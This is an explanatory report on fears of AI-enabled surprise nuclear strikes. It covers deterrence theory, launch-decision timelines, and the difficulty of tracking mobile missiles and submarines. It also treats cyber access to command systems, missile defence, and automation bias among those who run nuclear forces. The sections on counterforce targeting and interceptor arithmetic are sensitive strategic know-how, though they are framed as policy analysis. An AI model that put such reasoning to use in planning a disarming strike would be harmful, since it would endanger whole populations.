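# Fear of an AI-enabled surprise nuclear strike, and what a pledge of human control would change

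## What is a bolt-from-the-blue strike, and why do nuclear states fear one?

A bolt-from-the-blue strike is a large nuclear attack that one state launches on another in peacetime, without a prior crisis or warning. The attacker hopes to destroy the victim's nuclear weapons, or the system that controls them, before the victim can fire back. No state has ever attempted one, but American war planners feared it more than anything else for most of the Cold War. McDonnell recounts in *Bolts from the Blue, Monsters Under the Bed* (2017) that they pictured a massive Soviet attack that would come on an ordinary day and disarm the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, describes both superpowers as wary of such an attack throughout the Cold War.

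Artificial intelligence could affect this old fear in two ways. Software that searches satellite images and sonar recordings might help an attacker find weapons their owner believes are hidden. Software that interprets warning data might mislead officers and leaders into believing they are under attack. Both worries build on ideas strategists developed in the late 1950s, and the vocabulary has changed little since.

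A first strike opens a nuclear exchange, and a second strike is the attacked side's retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. Decapitation means killing the enemy's leaders or cutting the links they need to order retaliation. A first strike is pre-emptive if the attacker believes its rival is about to attack, and a bolt from the blue if the attacker has no such belief.

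In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes strategic stability as essentially the absence of pressure to strike first, even during a crisis. War can still happen under these conditions, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

### Deterrence depends on what survives

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, tried to show that two nuclear powers would not deter each other automatically. Many people in the West in the 1950s took comfort from the thought that they would. Wohlstetter thought most writers were wrong to compare arsenals before a war, because an attacker is deterred by the force that would survive the attack. Deterrence means "being able to strike back in spite of" it.

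The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, even a Russia with ten thousand missiles would be foolish to attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the ten bombers were spread over ten sites, each in a shelter that would be destroyed only if it fell inside a missile's crater, a given bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving so large an attack.

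Surviving the attack was also only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably through years of peace, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The attacker can study all six for years and choose when to strike. Wohlstetter complained that Western analysts imagined a cooperative enemy, who would send bombers over the Arctic through the main American warning line. On the public record, an average of about four per cent of the American bomber force was in the air, including aircraft without bombs or full tanks, though many people believed it was always a third.

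McDonnell notes that Wohlstetter assumed the Soviets were much more capable than they were, and the diplomat George Kennan thought at the time that the American worry about surprise attack was obsessive. But President Kennedy kept to the standard in a 1961 budget message, promising forces that could survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable losses. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted the message as among the most authoritative statements of American policy.

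### From sensor to order

Wohlstetter's third hurdle, deciding to retaliate and getting the order out, is the job of nuclear command and control. The term covers the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five functions from American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, adds that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, two demands that conflict at every point.

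The American system is the best documented. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) describes minute by minute how it would respond to a Russian missile attack.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust plumes and alert the warning teams |
| 4 | The warning teams must report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
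| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option, and the Pentagon war room checks the president's identity by code |
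| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to launch |

According to Blair, the president gets one minute of briefing and about seven minutes to think. American practice requires two physically different kinds of sensor to agree (the dual-phenomenology rule), but radars can't detect the missiles until they come into view, so some of the president's thinking time passes before radar can confirm the satellite warning.

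Other estimates differ, partly because they measure from different starting points to different end points. Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist, gives the president two to three minutes at best. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* allows less than a minute for the briefing and fewer than ten minutes for the decision. NTI starts with a flight time of half an hour and subtracts the time needed to launch a response, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes for detection, assessment, briefing and decision together. An attack could also leave much less than half an hour. Hays puts warning of a missile from a nearby submarine at only minutes, and Blair thinks that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection.

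The president decides alone. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join the conference that authenticates the order, but the chairman has described this role as part of the "chain of communication", outside the chain of command (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

This haste makes it possible to launch on warning, which means firing missiles from their silos after sensors report an attack and before the incoming warheads land. The opposite course is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever remains. According to the National Security Archive, early-warning radars gave the United States a rudimentary ability to launch on warning around 1960, with fifteen minutes' notice. Lewis uses the term "launch under attack" for firing while enemy missiles are in the air, while Hays reserves it for firing after the first explosions. Hays also notes that the United States deliberately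 keeps its own choice among these options vague so that an attacker can't plan around it.

Analysts disagree about whether the United States needs the option to fire promptly. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that it does not, because most American warheads are on submarines at sea that a surprise attack cannot reach. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) accept that a rushed president is more likely to miscalculate. They still recommend keeping the option because they think it complicates an adversary's plans and makes an attack less likely.

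### Where AI could enter

Early warning is the obvious use for AI. Software could learn to recognise a missile launch in sensor data, and Horowitz thinks faster recognition might regain some of the minutes in Blair's timeline. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulations, and an enemy might find ways to fool it.

AI could also affect the advice leaders receive. Hays quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, telling the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that there were opportunities to move towards adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote six months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures.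 The two statements seem to conflict, though perhaps the word "directly" reconciles them. Shanahan is more concerned about indirect influence. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence for an unrelated purpose, and the summary might feed an assessment that reaches the president without anyone in the room knowing that a model had helped to write it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, would make any error in the summary harder to catch.

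AI could also help to track enemy forces. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, seabed sensors might detect passing submarines, and algorithms might combine the results quickly enough to guide an attack. Another possible use is in uncrewed delivery vehicles. Horowitz cites Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone of uncertain status, as the sort of weapon that could wait near an enemy coast. Finally, a state could automate part of its retaliation. Most accounts agree that the Soviet Union did this with a system called Perimeter, which used no machine learning.

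AI can affect nuclear policy even if nuclear forces do not use it. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision, and Horowitz expects that fear to encourage them to adopt launch on warning and to delegate launch authority to commanders in advance. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection that includes Horowitz's article, describes the same reaction in states that think their weapons have become easier to destroy. Horowitz predicts that, in general, states confident in their second strike will take fewer dangerous risks with AI than states that doubt theirs. If that is right, AI will do the most harm where fear of a surprise strike is already greatest.

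### Fear as a motive for striking first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written at RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. Each may shoot anyway, because he suspects that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects him of being about to.

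The arithmetic of how much suspicion is enough comes from Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. Daniel Ellsberg was then a RAND economist, a decade before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. In a simplified form, count continued peace as zero. Let S be the cost of being struck first. Let F be the cost of striking first, which is the damage that the enemy's surviving weapons do in reply. A leader believes with probability p that the rival will strike if he waits. Waiting then costs p × S on average, and striking costs F whatever the rival had in mind. Fear alone favours a pre-emptive strike only if

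p × S > F, or equivalently p > F/S.

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If S is 100 and F, the damage from surviving enemy weapons, is 80, the leader should hold back unless an attack looks more than 80 per cent likely. If F falls to 40 because the leader's forces get better at destroying the enemy's, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. A leader who thinks the odds of an attack are even faces an average of 50 units of damage by waiting. That leader would do better to wait when F is 80 but to strike when F is 40, even though the rival's intentions are the same.

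The rival can make the same calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that each leader thinks the other's alarm in a crisis (the other's p) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When both thresholds are 0.8, each leader sees a 0.2 chance that the other is alarmed enough to strike, so both wait. If one side's threshold drops to 0.4, the other side's p rises from 0.2 to 0.6, although nobody has become more hostile. That other side would still wait, because its own threshold is 0.8. But if both thresholds drop to 0.4, each side sees a 0.6 chance of attack, which exceeds its threshold and gives it a reason to strike. The tipping point in this example is a shared threshold of 0.5. Real leaders in quiet times would expect much less alarm in each other, which makes the tipping point far lower, but a fall in one side's threshold still raises the other side's p.

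Changes in weapons often lower both thresholds. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put American medium-range missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The Soviets could destroy the missiles in a surprise attack, so the missiles would hardly worsen the outcome for Moscow of striking first. But they would be very useful in an American first strike, which lowered F for Washington and raised S for Moscow. Submarines and hardened missiles have the opposite effect, because they survive to retaliate but add little to a first strike. If a state's forces were so survivable that a rival would fare as badly by striking first as by being struck, the rival's threshold would be 1, and no amount of fear would justify pre-emption. Ellsberg suggested that the interaction of fears matters most when both thresholds are low.

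Schelling's own result complicates the popular picture of a spiral. Calculating players with full information went straight from peace to attack, and their fear of each other's fear added no steps in between. In his model, each player had a fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, whether from madness, accident or a misjudged interest, and both players knew both chances. Peace was worth 1 to each and a successful surprise attack 0.5. When each side's chance was 0.2, both still preferred to abstain. Once either side's chance passed 0.5, both attacked at once.

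Gradual escalation needs another cause, and Schelling found two. One is nervousness. The burglar's trembling hand frightens the householder, whose own hand starts to tremble. The other is an imperfect warning system, which can cause escalation even between rational players. A warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and with a given technology, reducing one error increases the other. A state that becomes more afraid will sensibly set its system to miss fewer attacks and accept more false alarms, any of which might trigger its own "retaliation". Its rival, now in more danger, reasonably does the same, which leaves both worse off.

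Rival states would both gain by agreeing to be less jumpy, but Schelling saw little hope of enforcing such an agreement, because no outsider can inspect how long officers will wait to be sure of an attack. He looked instead to measures a rival can see. A state might visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or a rich state might even pay to improve a poorer rival's warning system. Better warning technology would not necessarily help, since some improvements would tempt both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

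The F/S model treats F as a known number, but an attacker can only guess how many weapons will survive. An average of 40 might include a small chance of losing every major city, and few leaders would accept that risk on the basis of an average. The model also offers only two choices, while a frightened leader could disperse forces, raise the alert, telephone the rival, or plan to launch on warning. It leaves out allies, law and moral revulsion, and treats a government as a single calculating decision-maker. Ellsberg called the framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and listed erratic behaviour and unauthorised action among the dangers that no such calculation captures.

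### Opportunity as a motive

Fear plays little or no part in a true bolt from the blue. On a quiet day, the probability p that the rival is about to attack is close to zero, so a strike meant only to avert that attack would be pure loss. The attacker must instead want to be rid of an armed rival. If G is the gain from that and F is the loss from striking first, striking now yields G − F. With no fear at all, this beats peace only if G exceeds F.

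One formula combines the two motives. A strike looks better than waiting when p > (F − G)/S, where G is the gain from disarming the rival. If S is 100, F is 40 and G is 0, the threshold is 0.4, as before. If G is 30, the threshold falls to 0.1. If G is 45, it falls below zero, and the leader would strike even a rival known to be harmless.

Ellsberg argued that nuclear weapons on both sides do not by themselves rule this out, a point he credited to Wohlstetter. A vulnerable American force might threaten Russia with less destruction than Russia had already suffered, and Soviet leaders might come to see peace itself as very bad. G could therefore be not only conquest but also escape from a rivalry that a government expects to lose.

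The motives also tend to arise at different times. A crisis raises p, but it also prompts the other side to move its weapons out of harm's way, which raises F. In peacetime, a state has little reason to fear attack, but its enemy's weapons are most exposed. pimpale notes in the blog essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China both keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where an attack without warning would catch them. Horowitz doubts that anyone could track and hit such launchers once they scatter, but he makes an exception for a bolt from the blue, because the target is not yet trying to hide. Submarines already on patrol are not exposed in this way, so F may stay intolerable even in peacetime for anyone attacking a state that keeps enough of them at sea. Whether AI lowers F is a separate, contested question.

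### How likely it seems, and why states plan for it

Nobody can reliably quantify the danger, because states have used nuclear weapons in only one war, eighty years ago, and it is doubtful how much that case reveals about the present (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Official judgements of the danger since the Cold War have mostly been reassuring. In its 2013 guidance to the Pentagon, the Obama administration cited the "significantly diminished possibility of a disarming surprise nuclear attack", as Time reported, and asked for ways to rely less on launch under attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* welcomed the admission as important though late, while the Heritage Foundation's *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later* treated it as a dubious excuse for cutting back.

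Even so, the administration kept the ability to launch under attack. Five years later, the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping part of the force on alert every day, with the option of prompt launch, partly to deter a surprise first strike, according to McDonnell's *Prove It* (2018). Chambers and colleagues (2019) saw only a "low probability" that a president would ever feel pressure to launch weapons before they were destroyed, but they recommended spending to reduce it further.

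Some scholars think the scenario is taken too seriously. *Politically unthinkable*, a critique that uses the Soviet first strike as its case study, objects that nuclear-use scenarios don't engage with the record of wars and crises involving nuclear states. The objection has merit, because planners worked out in detail how a Soviet leader could carry out such an attack but thought much less carefully about why one would order it when there was no crisis.

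Governments still plan for a surprise strike partly because one that wrongly dismissed the threat could lose the country in an hour, and partly because the threat can change. As arsenals grew, according to NTI, planners worried less about losing every weapon and more about decapitation, which requires far fewer warheads. Forces also last for decades, so a government that builds only for today's risk may be stuck with unsuitable forces when the risk changes.

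McDonnell raises two possible reasons the fear faded, without settling which is right. Americans may have come to see that no state would take such a gamble, or American submarines may have become so hard to find, and American forces so strong, that the gamble stopped making sense. The first explanation would let governments relax about new technology. But if the second is right, the calm depends on F staying high, and a rival who learned to find the submarines could bring the fear back.

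## Could AI make a disarming first strike possible?

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker must destroy or disable its missiles in silos, missiles on trucks, and submarines, as well as the leaders who would order a reply and the communications links that would transmit the order. Strategists call complete success a "splendid first strike". Specialists writing in 2025 and 2026 mostly doubt that AI will make one possible against a large nuclear power. They worry more that small arsenals will become vulnerable, and a few think that a country with a big enough lead in AI could disarm even a large nuclear power in the 2030s.

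Better software can combine readings from many sensors, pick a faint signal out of noise, choose where a drone should search next, and find flaws in an enemy's code. It can't supply data that no sensor has collected, carry a radio signal through seawater, or make a missile fly faster.

### Silos

Rivals already know where each other's silos are, so AI adds little to the search. Concrete protects the missiles inside, but accurate weapons have been making that protection less effective for decades. According to pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that computers had since made nuclear forces everywhere far more vulnerable, because greater accuracy makes hardening less effective and remote sensing makes forces harder to hide.

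Silo missiles can also escape by launching on warning, unless the attack arrives too quickly. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026), a later article by the same blogger, notes that missiles from submarines near the coast could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes on a flattened path. On Blair's timeline, an American president has only just begun to deliberate by then, and the silo crews need at least another twelve minutes. But this speed comes from the submarine's position and has little to do with AI.

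### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. These are easy targets in garrison, but once they scatter, the attacker has to find them again. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described how crews can move in short bursts at night or under cloud, and hide in tunnels or under netting and bridges. The attacker must find every truck, deep inside enemy territory, within minutes or hours.

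Winter-Levy grants that AI looks well suited to finding launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have plenty of photographs to train on. Software that recognised launchers reliably might shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard by orders of magnitude.

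AI can analyse only the images that satellites are able to take. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that daylight and clear skies allow ordinary satellite photography for only about 30 per cent of hours over land. Using 2021 weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

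Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they used to be very expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 of them would cost at least $33 billion to design and build, and could image a given area in fine detail only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 plan. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently. But each one surveys ground at about a hundredth of the rate of the 2007 design, so the price per square kilometre has fallen far less than the price per satellite.

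Then the software has to tell launchers from other traffic. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a classifier that mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 per cent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies roughly a million similar vehicles per launcher. A second look with the same error rate would cut the 100 false targets to 0.01 per real one if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But it would probably remove fewer, because a truck that resembles a launcher once is likely to resemble one again.

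Targeting software can also be overconfident. The US Air Force trained an experimental targeting program on oblique views of a single missile, then tested it on several missiles viewed from almost overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. That test dates from 2021 or earlier, and recognition errors are the sort of obstacle better AI is most likely to remove.

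It is harder to train an AI to recognise disguises that the defender has never shown in peacetime. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle would look exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry and be hidden among hundreds of thousands of real ones. A defender could also deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for every real one, and use generative AI to produce plausible traffic for them to send.

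Even a perfectly identified launcher can move before a warhead arrives. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher but loses it as it drives off at 60 km/h, and a warhead arrives 30 minutes later. The launcher could be anywhere within 30 km, an area of about 2,800 square km (π × 30²). If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, it covers about 28 square km, so the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover everywhere that one launcher could be. Cutting the delay to ten minutes reduces the area to about 310 square km and the number of warheads needed to at least 11.

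Roads and terrain would make the real area smaller. A satellite that kept the truck in view and sent updates to a missile in flight would remove most of the uncertainty. But Horowitz says that assuming simultaneous real-time tracking and striking "places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies".

The attacker could also keep conventional weapons loitering in the region, ready to strike as soon as the order comes. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, describes this scenario in ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI*. He says such weapons might replace the two or three nuclear weapons that the United States could otherwise need for a single launcher in a forest. But aircraft can't patrol over a rival's territory in peacetime, and in wartime they would have to survive its air defences.

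Analysts have long disagreed about how hard it is to track and destroy mobile missiles. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, thought the huge American arsenal left the survival of China's DF-31 launchers in some doubt, but questioned whether a proposed American space radar could track them persistently. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that scholars still vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they assumed crews would not use their launchers as well as they could.

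### Submarines

Submarines on patrol are even harder to find, mostly because of physics. Seawater is almost opaque to radar. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean is noisy and engineers design the boats to be quiet. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

In the optimistic case for AI, software could combine many weak clues: sonar recordings, the small disturbance a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the faint wake visible to satellite radar. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine the software found.

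Fetter and Sankaran estimate how many sensors it would take to search for American missile submarines, which can roam almost 300 million square km and still reach targets in Russia. They consider a hypothetical reliable magnetic sensor with a range of 5 km; the range of conventional ones is a few hundred metres against a well-shielded submarine. Watching the whole area continuously would take millions of these sensors, floating in the sea. Sweeping it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones, all operating constantly, and a submarine moving at only 5 knots could be more than 200 km away by the next sweep.

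Pimpale is more hopeful about satellites. Research has shown that radar can detect some submarine wakes. Fetter and Sankaran respond to the general claim about wakes by arguing that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of only 10–20 cm, which radar might detect if the operator already knew where to point it. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, there is no detectable surface wave. So a captain who stays slow and deep can avoid wake detection, however good the software is. Pimpale also says that laser sensors, which don't need a wake, might find even a stationary boat within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather.

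Pimpale agrees that only underwater drones could continuously track a submarine, and expects AI to make them far better at operating alone. Horowitz thinks their limited size and power, and the difficulty of communicating under water, would remain serious obstacles. A drone that finds a submarine is little use to the attacker until it can report the submarine's position. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that any drone without nuclear power could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.

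Geography makes submarines easier to track in some places. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Sensors in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, might also detect submarines. But Russian and Chinese submarines generally patrol closer to home, where their own navies can protect them. Horowitz also thinks that monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which must use known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve first.

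Former officials disagree about how long submarines can stay hidden. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, said it was infeasible to keep hiding something hundreds of feet long, and that the United States couldn't count on doing so even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi didn't think transparent oceans were close, but said that even a 10 per cent rise in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. McGuire argues that AI needs much less signal than older methods. This is probably true, but some signal still has to reach a sensor, and Fetter and Sankaran's figures suggest that most of the ocean won't have one nearby.

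### Leaders and their communications

An attacker who can't find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. American command and control alone consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Winter-Levy thinks AI might help track mobile command posts or target airborne ones. AI would do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

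An attacker could more plausibly get into nuclear systems through software flaws. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines. More recently it has identified serious weaknesses in newer weapons, including the Columbia-class submarine and the Sentinel missile. AI now makes such flaws easier to find, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration. Pimpale thinks a rival could use AI-discovered flaws to confuse or delay a launch-on-warning system, though probably not to take it over.

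Past cyber attacks on military systems have had mixed results. In 2007 Israel reportedly hacked Syria's air defences and bombed an unfinished reactor without losing an aircraft. Russia disabled Viasat satellite modems just before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Ukrainian forces still defended effectively. Fetter and Sankaran note that none of the more than 100 later cyber attacks on satellite systems in that war was as sophisticated. They suspect that such attacks work best once, against a victim who isn't expecting them.

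A nuclear attacker would also have to rely on code that it had never tried on the real target. Winter-Levy notes that a live test could look like the start of a war, while a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret network. The attacker would probably need access long in advance, and the defender might find the intrusion. Defenders can also use AI to find and patch flaws in their own systems.

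For these reasons Winter-Levy sees cyber attack mainly as a way to buy time for strikes on submarines and launchers. Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" containing the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the state has been destroyed, and Russia has its Perimeter system.

Fetter and Sankaran conclude that cyber weapons are unlikely to tempt a state into a nuclear first strike, though a state that had already decided on one might add them to the plan. Ordinary spying may be the greater danger, because a government that finds an intruder in its command network during a crisis can't easily tell whether the intruder came to read messages or to block them.

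### How many weapons would survive?

In Ellsberg's threshold, F is the damage from surviving weapons, so an attacker cares about the whole range of possible outcomes. Suppose the victim has 100 launchers and the attacker destroys each independently with probability 0.97. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
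|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 97% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

To be 95 per cent sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each one. Submarines make the attacker's task harder. If four are at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each, the chance of sinking all four is 66 per cent. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

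Real failures would be correlated. If an attacker uses one algorithm to find all the launchers, one good disguise may hide all of them. In an extreme case, the attacker would have a 97 per cent chance of finding and destroying every launcher and a 3 per cent chance of finding none and facing the entire force. The average number of survivors would still be three. The attacker can't tell from that average whether failures are independent or correlated, and it can't rehearse the attack to find out.

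### Missile defence

Missile defence matters here because it can stop the few missiles that a first strike misses. According to pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors designed for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit. They would stop very little of a full Russian attack. But suppose an attacker with the same equipment has a 97 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead missiles in its first strike, and fires four interceptors at each survivor. If the shots are independent, each survivor has about a 4 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that nothing lands rises from 5 per cent without interceptors to about 88 per cent with them. This is why pimpale says missile defence makes the scheme viable.

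The example's assumptions strongly favor the attacker. Many missiles carry several warheads, and decoys cost much less than interceptors, so one surviving submarine could exhaust the stock of interceptors. AI might help separate warheads from decoys, but Winter-Levy notes that the software would need good data about an enemy's decoys, which the enemy has strong reason to hide or falsify.

Interceptors in orbit could in principle hit missiles before they release their decoys. But because satellites circle the Earth, only a small fraction are within reach of a launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post on large AI leads, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000. Dividing one figure by the other suggests that it could stop around 60 such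 missiles fired together from one area, and fewer missiles of a faster type. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survive a good first strike, but not nearly enough to stop a large arsenal launched on warning.

Even a perfect missile defence would not stop another state from sending a nuclear torpedo into a harbour or smuggling a bomb into the country in advance.

### Would a large AI lead change the answer?

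Pimpale mainly argues that these obstacles are matters of cost, and that AI could change the costs for one side only. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without comparable AI still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage reverses. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

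The evidence for this comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22 per cent. Pimpale regards most of both as mental work that AI could do. But even if AI made all of it free, 31–51 per cent of spending would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that the price of bought-in parts also covers a lot of research and testing. For example, a device that orients a satellite by the stars can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars of components. That makes a tenfold saving conceivable, but it would require much more than automating office work.

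Speed matters as much as cost. pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build the forces for a disarming strike, and would answer the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could invent new ones. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that "windows of vulnerability" could open if AI advanced faster than rivals adapted. But they think the defender usually has the easier job, because it can build decoys, cover roads with netting, dig deeper or drive its launchers faster without the best AI. They also expect armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt a capability than laboratories take to invent it.

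Leaders would also have to trust the result. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's conclusion that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and stake the country on it. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whom both guests cite, argues that some tracking problems may be computationally intractable even for very advanced AI, and that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance.

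Experts also disagree about the value of a partly successful strike. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI seems much more likely to improve the odds of limiting damage than to guarantee the destruction of every weapon, so those who favour damage limitation have more reason to want it and more reason to fear a rival having it. The studies introduced in Glaser's *The End of MAD?* (2025) suggest overall that American prospects for limiting damage are "poor and declining".

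In June 2025 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that large and varied nuclear forces would probably stay secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, might become more vulnerable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects much more from AI, but it also considers the small nuclear powers the easiest to disarm. It expects China to keep its deterrent because the country has its own AI industry, and Russia to fall behind over time.

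### Why belief matters, and why rivals can't check

A state acts on its own estimate of how much of its arsenal would survive a first strike, so it may respond to a rival's capability even if that capability isn't real. SIPRI stresses that a state which thinks its forces have become vulnerable may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Pimpale expects states to build more weapons and shorten their decision times before any of the new systems are complete.

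A rival could also exploit the belief. Fetter and Sankaran describe a state that disables part of an enemy's defences in a crisis, then threatens to disable the enemy's nuclear weapons next. The threat might be a bluff, but the enemy would have little time to find out.

Countries can learn something about a rival's capabilities from its hardware. They can count its satellites, and would notice a vast network of ocean sensors or a new missile shield. Software that extracts more from existing data leaves no such visible sign, because the satellites and their orbits stay the same. Winter-Levy warns that if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, its adversaries might not know.

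The side with the software can't easily settle the matter either. According to Pimpale, a state that reveals its capability might frighten a rival into giving way without a war, but would also show the rival what to counter. A state without the capability would find it just as hard to prove it had none, because showing its current programs would reveal intelligence secrets and wouldn't show what it might install next month.

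## How readily do people defer to a machine's judgement?

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war if officers and leaders believed a wrong assessment it gave them, even if it didn't make weapons any easier to find. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, and have found it easy to produce. It is much less clear how often the people who run nuclear forces would make this mistake.

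Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing an event because the machine didn't flag it, as when an officer overlooks a real missile because the software raised no alarm. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when an officer reports an attack because the software indicated one, even though the radar showed an empty sky.

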